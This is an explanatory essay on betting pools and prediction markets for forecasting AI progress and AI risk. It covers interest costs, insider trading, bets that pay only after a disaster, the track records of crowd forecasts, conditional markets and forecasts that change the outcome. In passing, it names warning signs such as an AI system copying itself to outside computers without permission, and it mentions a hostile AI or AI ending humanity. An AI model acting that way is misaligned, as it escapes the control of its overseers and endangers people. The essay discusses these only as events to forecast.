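Bets on an event five years away could make up as much as 17.8% of the pool even if every informed person knew the event was impossible, because betting against it would earn less than 4% a year. If the operator also keeps 20% of the pool, the wait and the operator's cut together cost bettors as much as a 34% take with no wait.

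The operator of a pool holds all the money, so it can invest the pot and pay the winners the interest to compensate them for the wait. At 4%, a pot of $100,000 would grow to about $121,700 in five years. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions for the same reason. But people who think they can earn more than 4% elsewhere would still be reluctant to bet, and everyone would have to trust the operator to still be in business in five years.

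Lionel Page and Robert Clemen predicted in 2013 that long waits would push prices towards 50%, and they found this pattern in exchange data. Prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before a result and clearly biased for events further off. Le found something similar in a much larger set of trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the exponent b, which corrects the odds, averaged 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month before the end. Ignoring the other term of the correction, an exponent of 1.32 means that a price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of about 14%.

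Le says the movement towards 50% occurs in every subject, but its size varies widely. More than a month ahead, b was 1.74 for sports, so a price of 20 cents would imply a probability of 8%. For entertainment, b was 0.96, so prices were about right.

Lost interest probably explains only part of the pattern. If the true probability is 14%, someone who bets against the event at 80 cents expects to gain nearly 8%. That would make up for almost two years of lost interest at 4% a year, so lost interest alone can't explain such an error in a contract with three months left. Traders may want a much higher return than 4%, or they may disagree more about distant events, which can also push prices towards 50%.

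These results don't provide a correction for AI milestones. Le has no category for technology and puts Polymarket's questions on technology launches under "Other", with celebrity events and memes. The study's longest period also includes every contract with more than a month left, so a contract with six weeks left is treated the same as one with two years left.

### Where the money goes

Technology markets of all kinds drew $260 million on Polymarket up to 29 March 2026, or 1.1% of the money in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's sample. Sports drew 37% and politics 28%. The 4,308 technology markets averaged about $60,000 each, more than twice the average for a sports market, so technology questions aren't all neglected. But the amounts varied enormously from one technology market to another.

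| Question | Money traded | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Which company will have the best AI model at the end of June 2026? | $16.1 million | Before the 30 June deadline |
| What will Anthropic be worth when it goes public? | $319,365 | August to early November 2026 |
| Will any of four AI companies pause for safety before 2027? | $27,258 | December 2024 to February 2026 |
| Will the US lift its ban on foreign access to Claude Fable 5? | $334 | Shortly after opening, June 2026 |

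The first figure comes from Blockchain News' *Trump eases Anthropic security fears as Polymarket odds slip to 94.7%* and the second from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*. People traded nearly twelve times as much on Anthropic's valuation in less than three months as they had in 14 months on whether an AI company would pause for safety. Traders seem to put their money into business news and contests with a near deadline.

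Struct (2026) lists 14 traders and 21 transactions for the market on Claude Fable 5, but the market was still new. Kalshi also took bets on when access would return, and its news site gave a 57% chance of that happening before July. Questions on a pause attract few people even when they are free to enter. The play-money copy of the Metaculus question had 57 traders and a price of 12%.

Kalshi's market on a pause in AI research had almost no trading by June. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) recorded a price of 10% on 3 June and $4 of trading in the previous 24 hours. With so little trading, a quoted price may be days out of date.

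Even the reported totals can exaggerate how much people have at stake. Kalshi's own page showed over $27,000 for the same market, but months later ClearMarket put the total at about $5,000. This is probably because Kalshi counts each contract as $1, while ClearMarket counts what buyers paid. The two figures would roughly agree if the average contract had cost 18 cents.

### People who already know the answer

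Staff at AI companies have some of the best information about AI milestones. They may know weeks before anyone else that a model has passed a test or that a training run won't start on time. Employees who knew of Anthropic's delay before 30 November could have bet on a pause with a large advantage over the public.

Kalshi forbids betting by insiders. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* reproduces the rules for the pause contract, which ban anyone with material non-public information and employees of the organisations that Kalshi uses as sources. The four AI companies are among those sources, so none of their staff may bet. Kalshi also uses the developer as the source for contracts on when a model will come out. The source for the leaderboard contract is LMSys, so only a ban on using non-public information, not one on sources' employees, would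 cover an AI company's staff.

AI companies have their own rules about using confidential information to bet. WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for doing so on prediction markets. The article also described suspicious betting in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 new Polymarket accounts together bet more than $300,000 on the right outcome. New accounts rarely start with such large and accurate bets, though this doesn't prove that the bettors were insiders.

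Robin Hanson and others have argued that prediction markets should let insiders bet because their information improves the forecast. Suppose the odds in a pool imply a 30% chance that a model will pass a dangerous-capability test, and twenty employees know that it has already passed in private. If they all obey a ban on insider betting, the implied chance stays near 30%, and anyone who relies on that forecast prepares too little.

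But insiders' profits come from other bettors. If outsiders expect to lose to people who know the answer, they will stay away, and the insiders will have nobody to win from. Employees can also influence some outcomes. An employee who has bet against a release before July could find reasons to delay it, and one who has bet that a model will pass a safety test could overlook a failure.

These problems seem serious enough to justify banning staff from betting publicly, at least on outcomes they can influence. A ban would harm the forecast less than one might expect, because informed people in a pool have good reason to wait until the last minute, and their bets would then give little warning. Small pools also offer them little money, and an employee would be foolish to risk a job for part of the $27,258 traded on a pause. Insiders are more likely to bet in the large markets about release dates,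 where their information has the least value for safety.

A company can still use its employees' knowledge by running a private pool with free tickets, as Intel did for sales. A regulator could have access to the results. The company would have to keep bets anonymous so that employees trust that a pessimistic bet won't harm their careers.

If a market allows insiders, outsiders can't identify them by the size of their bets. In Le's data on political contracts at Kalshi, prices were less accurate in trades of more than 100 contracts than in trades of a single contract. A price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 81% in the large trades and 73% in the single-contract trades. The difference was much less certain on Polymarket.

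### Bets that pay only after a disaster

Manifold has hosted play-money questions on whether AI will wipe out humanity by a given year. Nobody who bets yes can ever collect, so people who think the risk is high have no financial reason to bet that way.

Less extreme disasters cause a milder version of the problem. Let v be the value of a dollar to a bettor after the disaster, compared with its value if there is no disaster. If the bettor gives the disaster a probability p and its pool share is s, a dollar on yes is worth vp/s on average, and a dollar on no is worth (1 − p)/(1 − s). With no take, the two are equally good when

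s/(1 − s) = v × p/(1 − p).

So the pool's odds are v times the odds the bettor believes. If everyone thinks there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would make money worth a tenth as much to them (v = 0.1), the disaster's share of the pool will be only 2.4%, and if v is 0, its share will be 0.

A pool can overstate the chance of a smaller disaster, because people use the bet as insurance. Someone who expects to lose their job if an AI system crashes the economy might value a dollar twice as much in that case. With v at 2, a believed chance of 20% gives a share of 33%.

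Other costs can keep the price of even a worthless bet above zero. If an exchange prices human extinction within five years at 5%, someone who bets against it stands to gain about 5.3% over the five years, or about 1% a year. Few people will lock up their money for that. The price may therefore be too low because nobody can collect on yes, or too high because betting on no earns so little.

One fix is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 2% a year above inflation, the $100 would have grown to $129 by then. The bet was therefore worthwhile for him if he put the chance of repayment above about 65%, and so the chance of disaster below about 35%.

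This arrangement is in effect a loan that lets a pessimist benefit while money is still useful. The lender has to trust the borrower to repay it many years later, which works between two well-known people but would be hard to offer to anonymous bettors. A pool could do this only by paying one side before the result is known.

Hanson has suggested trading tickets to a refuge instead. The price of a ticket should rise when a disaster looks more likely, because the ticket would be useful during the disaster. This might work for a pandemic or a nuclear war. For AI, buyers would have to believe that the refuge could keep out a hostile system much more capable than the people who built the refuge.

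An organiser can also settle a market without ever observing the outcome. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed such a design in 2023. People state their probabilities one after another, each seeing all the earlier answers, and the market has some chance of ending after each answer. When it ends, the organiser treats the last forecast as if it were the truth and pays most of the earlier participants according to how closely they matched it.

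Suppose the current forecast is 10% and a participant expects the last person to say 30%. With logarithmic scoring, the reward for changing the forecast from 10% to q is proportional to

0.3 log(q/0.1) + 0.7 log((1 − q)/0.9).

This comes to 0.125 for an answer of 20%, 0.154 for 30% and 0.071 for 50%. The best answer is the one the participant expects the last person to give. If later participants are honest and learn from everyone before them, the last one will know the most, and a participant's best guess of that person's forecast is their own honest estimate.

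Srinivasan and his co-authors proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But withholding new evidence can also be an equilibrium. If everyone expects the last person to repeat 10%, repeating 10% pays best, whatever people privately believe. The method also can't correct a mistake that all the participants share, because it never compares their forecasts with what actually happens.

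Betting on warning signs is the most practical fix. People could bet on whether an AI system will copy itself to outside computers without permission by a certain date, or cause a stated amount of damage well short of a catastrophe. The operator can settle such bets, and the winners can spend their money. If a warning sign had a 20% chance and experts thought it would lead to disaster one time in ten, the risk by that route would be 2%. But the pool would test only the 20%, and the calculation would leave out any disaster that came without the warning.

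## How good are crowd forecasts of AI, and are they good enough for safety decisions?

Parimutuel pools have no track record on AI milestones, but people have forecast AI progress in tournaments, surveys and expert panels, on forecasting sites and on exchanges. Many of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Most of the forecasts that were far off were wrong because AI improved faster than people expected.

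### Forecasts of test scores

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts on 172 questions, many of them about threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subject and the rest were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments on world politics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scored the first 38 questions to settle. Four of them were about how well AI systems would do on tests.

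| Test | Superforecasters' probability for the actual result | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' squared error was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have had an error of 0.25.

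The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So a general distrust of technology doesn't explain the AI errors, and raising every technology forecast would have made the climate forecasts worse.

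*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reviews Steinhardt's forecasting contests of 2021 to 2023, in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

A crowd that expected fast progress did better. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The research organisation Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

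| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
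| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were clearly too low. This is a good result for a year in which some of the scores more than doubled. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, even though the forecasters were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone.

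The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question. Three questions are too few to judge skill well, but they are much more relevant to safety decisions than questions about test scores. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category, so a pool would have had to refund those bets.

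### The mathematical results of 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its new expert panel how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve one. The panel consists of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

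Two of the problems were solved within about 15 months. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within 88 hours. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

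In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that his company and the mathematicians it was working with might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Some panellists relied on this remark, while more sceptical ones ignored or dismissed it. A different company solved the problem about 20 months later, so the remark was a better guide than the panel's median.

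However, the panel's question hasn't settled, because it requires the Clay Institute to recognise a solution, which can happen only at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the panel, gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030 (the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). The institute is withholding the Riemann prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The experts' 10% for 2027 will therefore probably score as too high, although AI solved the problems sooner than most of them expected.

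Metaculus, where people state probabilities without staking money, asked when someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that its central estimate was 2035 days before the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

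A median date also doesn't show how uncertain a crowd is. An older Metaculus estimate, which the site showed beside casens' *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021), had a median date of April 2044 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2030 to February 2075, so the forecasters gave a 25% chance of a proof before mid-2030. They were wrong about the most likely date, but they hadn't ruled out an early one.

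Play-money traders on Manifold also expected no proof soon, though their prices are undated. In *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, 16 traders put 75% on no proof, 20% on a proof by humans and AI together and 3% on a proof by AI alone. In *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, 24 traders gave AI a 29% chance of doing so before 2027.

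### Whether forecasts lean towards too slow

Early results on date questions exaggerate how late forecasts are, because only the milestones that came early have been scored. Suppose a crowd is perfectly calibrated on 100 milestones and gives each one a median date ten years away. If each milestone has the same chance of happening every year, that chance is 6.7%, so about seven will happen in the first year. The crowd's median dates for those seven will be at least nine years too late. Milestones that take 30 years will balance them, but they can't be scored yet.

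Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this flaw, so they are better evidence. On those questions, forecasters in the 2022 tournament clearly underestimated progress, while those in the AI Digest survey underestimated it only slightly. Who takes part seems to matter a lot. A pool that attracted mainly AI enthusiasts might not underestimate progress, or might even overestimate it.

Early results are also coming in for the expert panel's short-range forecasts. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the end-of-year time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three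 days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Revisions can reveal bias in forecasts before any question is resolved. Someone who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now, so a good forecaster's revisions go up about as much as they go down over time. Among panellists who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. A single revision could reflect surprising news, but if the panel keeps revising upwards every year, readers would have reason to expect another upward revision and allow for it.

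### Markets against polls

A fair comparison between a market and a poll requires the same question, with the same rules, on the same day. Such pairs are hard to find for AI. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* stood at 69% for the 2025 contest at one point before it settled, a squared error of 0.10. The tournament's errors were much higher, at 0.84 and 0.95, but it took place in 2022, so the Manifold traders had seen much more of what AI could do.

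Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% with 173 traders, while the expert panel gave 20%. The market's squared error will be 0.48 against the panel's 0.64 if both questions settle as yes, and 0.10 against 0.04 if both settle as no. But the questions have different rules, and the panel's would count work in which AI only assisted. Outside AI, the auctions on economic statistics were only slightly more accurate than a survey, and small laboratory markets did worse than repeated polls, so there is no strong reason to expect a large difference between markets and panels in either direction.

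Markets do react faster. After the Riemann proof, Kalshi's price for someone resolving P versus NP, another Clay problem, before 2028 went from 5% to over 50% in a week. The odds rose from 1:19 to more than 1:1. For the proof alone to justify that change, it would have to be more than 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be resolved before 2028 as if it won't. Mowshowitz thinks the new price was an overreaction and the old one was too low. He also found the prices for different years inconsistent, with 16% on a verified solution in the next 37 days but far too little on the years after 2028. A company that checked the price once a week would have received two very different warnings, and perhaps neither was right.

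### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose each person's error has a typical size of σ, and a fraction ρ of its variance comes from something that affects everybody equally, such as an outdated article. The average of n forecasts then has a typical error of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, because individual errors cancel. The first doesn't depend on n at all. If people typically miss by 20 percentage points, the average misses by this much:

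| Forecasters | No shared error (ρ = 0) | Half the variance shared (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 14.8 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 14.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 14.1 points |

If everyone's estimate is between 1% and 15%, no average of them, including a median or a pool share, can reach 50%. Recalibration can raise the forecast that far, but only if earlier forecasts erred in the same direction. Le's correction, fitted to political contracts, moves prices away from 50% and would have lowered the superforecasters' 2.3% for an olympiad gold to 0.1%.

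Much of the error that AI forecasters share comes from information that companies keep private. Alpöge worked with models that the public could not use, while outsiders all had to extrapolate from the same released models and published scores. An AI model's forecast isn't an independent opinion either. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated."

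Betting has one advantage over a poll here, because a single dissenter can bet a lot of money in a pool but hardly changes the median of 300 answers. If the operator took no cut, anyone who believed that an outcome with a 2.3% share had a 20% chance would expect to get back almost $9 for each dollar of a small bet. A shared error therefore lasts only if the people who know better can't bet or don't bother. For AI milestones, those people are mostly company staff, whom exchanges ban.

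### The probability at which a precaution pays

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss. On average, it saves more than it costs if the probability of the loss is above 5%. If the precaution works only half the time, the probability must be above 10%. A betting pool on the danger doesn't measure how well the precaution works.

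Now suppose the pool price is 8%. Although this is above the 5% threshold for acting, the price alone doesn't settle whether to act. By Manski's calculation, a price of 8% is compatible with a mean belief anywhere from 0.6% to 15.4%, and that range doesn't account for the take or for errors that all the bettors share. If the true probability could be anything from 2% to 15%, a precaution that costs 1 could save as little as 0.4 or as much as 3.

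The answer depends on how likely each possibility is. If the probability of the loss is either 2% or 15%, and w is the chance that it is 15%, the overall probability is (2 + 13w)%, which is above 5% when w is more than 23%. To estimate w, the company needs to know how often events priced at 8% have happened in similar pools, but no such record exists for AI.

The company might do better to find out more first. If w is 30%, the overall probability is 5.9%, so it should take the precaution at a cost of 1. If it could learn the true probability beforehand, it would take the precaution only if that probability was 15%, and its expected cost would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. Timely information is therefore worth up to 0.42, almost half the cost of the precaution.

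In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold, and the experts gave it 8.6%. With the same 5% threshold for taking a precaution, a company that trusted the experts would have acted, while one that trusted the superforecasters would have done nothing.

Large errors can also be harmless. The AI Digest forecasters gave OpenAI only a 30% chance of raising its rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons, which it did. A company with a threshold of 5% would have prepared anyway. If the precaution had cost 10 instead of 1, the threshold would have been 50%, and the company would not have prepared on the same forecast. On this record, crowd forecasts are more useful for justifying cheap precautions against large losses than for deciding on expensive measures such as halting development.

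### A forecast as a trigger in company policy

Forecasts already have a formal role in at least one company's rules. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which applies if the company either observes or expects a large enough acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

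A trigger based on a forecast gives a company time to prepare, which matters when security improvements take months. But the company makes the forecast itself and could predict slower progress to avoid the extra precautions. An outside crowd would be harder to influence but would know less. METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration in the same month with access to internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. Bettors in a public pool would not have seen that evidence.

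Outside forecasters had been doubtful about very large accelerations in AI progress. METR (2025) reported that experts gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of only 20.5%, and superforecasters 18%, even assuming that tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The forecasters also thought that success at day-long research tasks would give them little new information, since many already expected it by 2027. Such forecasts could help a company choose its triggers, because a test is a useful warning only if passing it would change people's expectations.

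### Pools that refund bets if a policy is not adopted

A government considering a pause on large training runs wants to know how the pause would change the risk. It could open two pools on whether a serious AI incident will happen next year, one that counts only if the government adopts the pause and one that counts only if it doesn't. The pool whose condition isn't met refunds every bet.

The refund doesn't distort the price. Let a be the chance that the government adopts the pause, p the chance of an incident if it does, and s the share of yes. With no take, a dollar on yes returns on average

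a × p/s + (1 − a)

and a dollar on no returns a × (1 − p)/(1 − s) + (1 − a). The refund is the same in both, so the two bets are equally good when s = p. But the refund does reduce the reward for being right. If the chance of a pause is 10%, a bettor who finds an error makes only a tenth of the usual expected profit, so few people will do much research.

The difference between the two prices can mislead even if both are perfectly accurate, because governments are more likely to adopt a pause when things look dangerous. In this example, the pause always halves the risk.

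| | Alarming situation | Calm situation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the government adopts the pause | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an incident with no pause | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of an incident with a pause | 15% | 1% |

The government adopts the pause 24% of the time, and two-thirds of those cases are alarming situations. The pool that counts only if there is a pause should therefore have a price of 10.3%. The other pool should have a price of 3.5%, because almost all of its cases are calm. A minister who compared the two prices would conclude that a pause triples the risk.

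The prices reflect the correlation between pauses and incidents, not the effect of a pause. If the government decided by coin toss, the prices would be 3.8% with the pause and 7.6% without it, and comparing them would correctly measure the pause's effect. A government could make the prices meaningful by promising to decide at random one time in twenty and to refund all bets the other nineteen times. But few governments would leave such a decision to chance, and bettors would have even less reason to do research. An easier remedy is to publish all the evidence the government will use before betting closes. If bettors know as much as the government, they will learn nothing more about the danger from its decision.

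It is safer to use conditional forecasts to read warning signs than to choose policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel about the chance of catastrophes under different scenarios for AI progress. The correlation between progress and catastrophe is enough to judge how worried to be if progress turns out to be rapid, but judging whether slowing progress would make the world safer requires knowing the causal effect of slowing it.

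### Forecasts that change the outcome

If a company acts on a price, its action can make the price wrong. Suppose the chance of an incident is 15% without a precaution and 1% with it, and the company has said it will take the precaution if the pool price goes above 5%. At a price of 15%, the company would take the precaution and the true chance would be 1%, so bettors should bet against an incident. At a price of 1%, the company would not take it and the true chance would be 15%, so they should bet on one. No price is correct, and the pool would probably hover around 5% while bettors guessed whether it would close above or below that threshold.

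A gradual response avoids this. Suppose the company spends more on safety as the price s rises, so that the chance of an incident is 15% × (1 − 10s) for prices up to 10%. A price of 6% is then correct, because it leads to enough spending to reduce the chance to 6%. But the chance would be 15% if the company stopped responding, so an outsider would be wrong to conclude from the 6% price that the danger was modest.

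Scores also become misleading when people act on a forecast. If a pool gives an incident a 60% chance and the warning leads a company to prevent it, the pool scores worse than one that gave it a 5% chance and prompted no action. The people who bet on the incident also lose their money, so bettors who expect the warning to work will not bet on it. A forecast can also make the event it predicts come sooner. For example, if a pool gives a rival's breakthrough a high chance, a company might cut its testing short to keep up, which would speed up the breakthrough.

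One way to limit the problem is to bet on something that the precaution doesn't affect. Better security at a company lowers the chance that someone will steal a dangerous model, but hardly changes the chance that the company will build one. A pool on whether a model will pass a test of dangerous capabilities could therefore trigger tighter security without undermining its own forecast. A pause in training would undermine the forecast, because it would delay the result that people had bet on.
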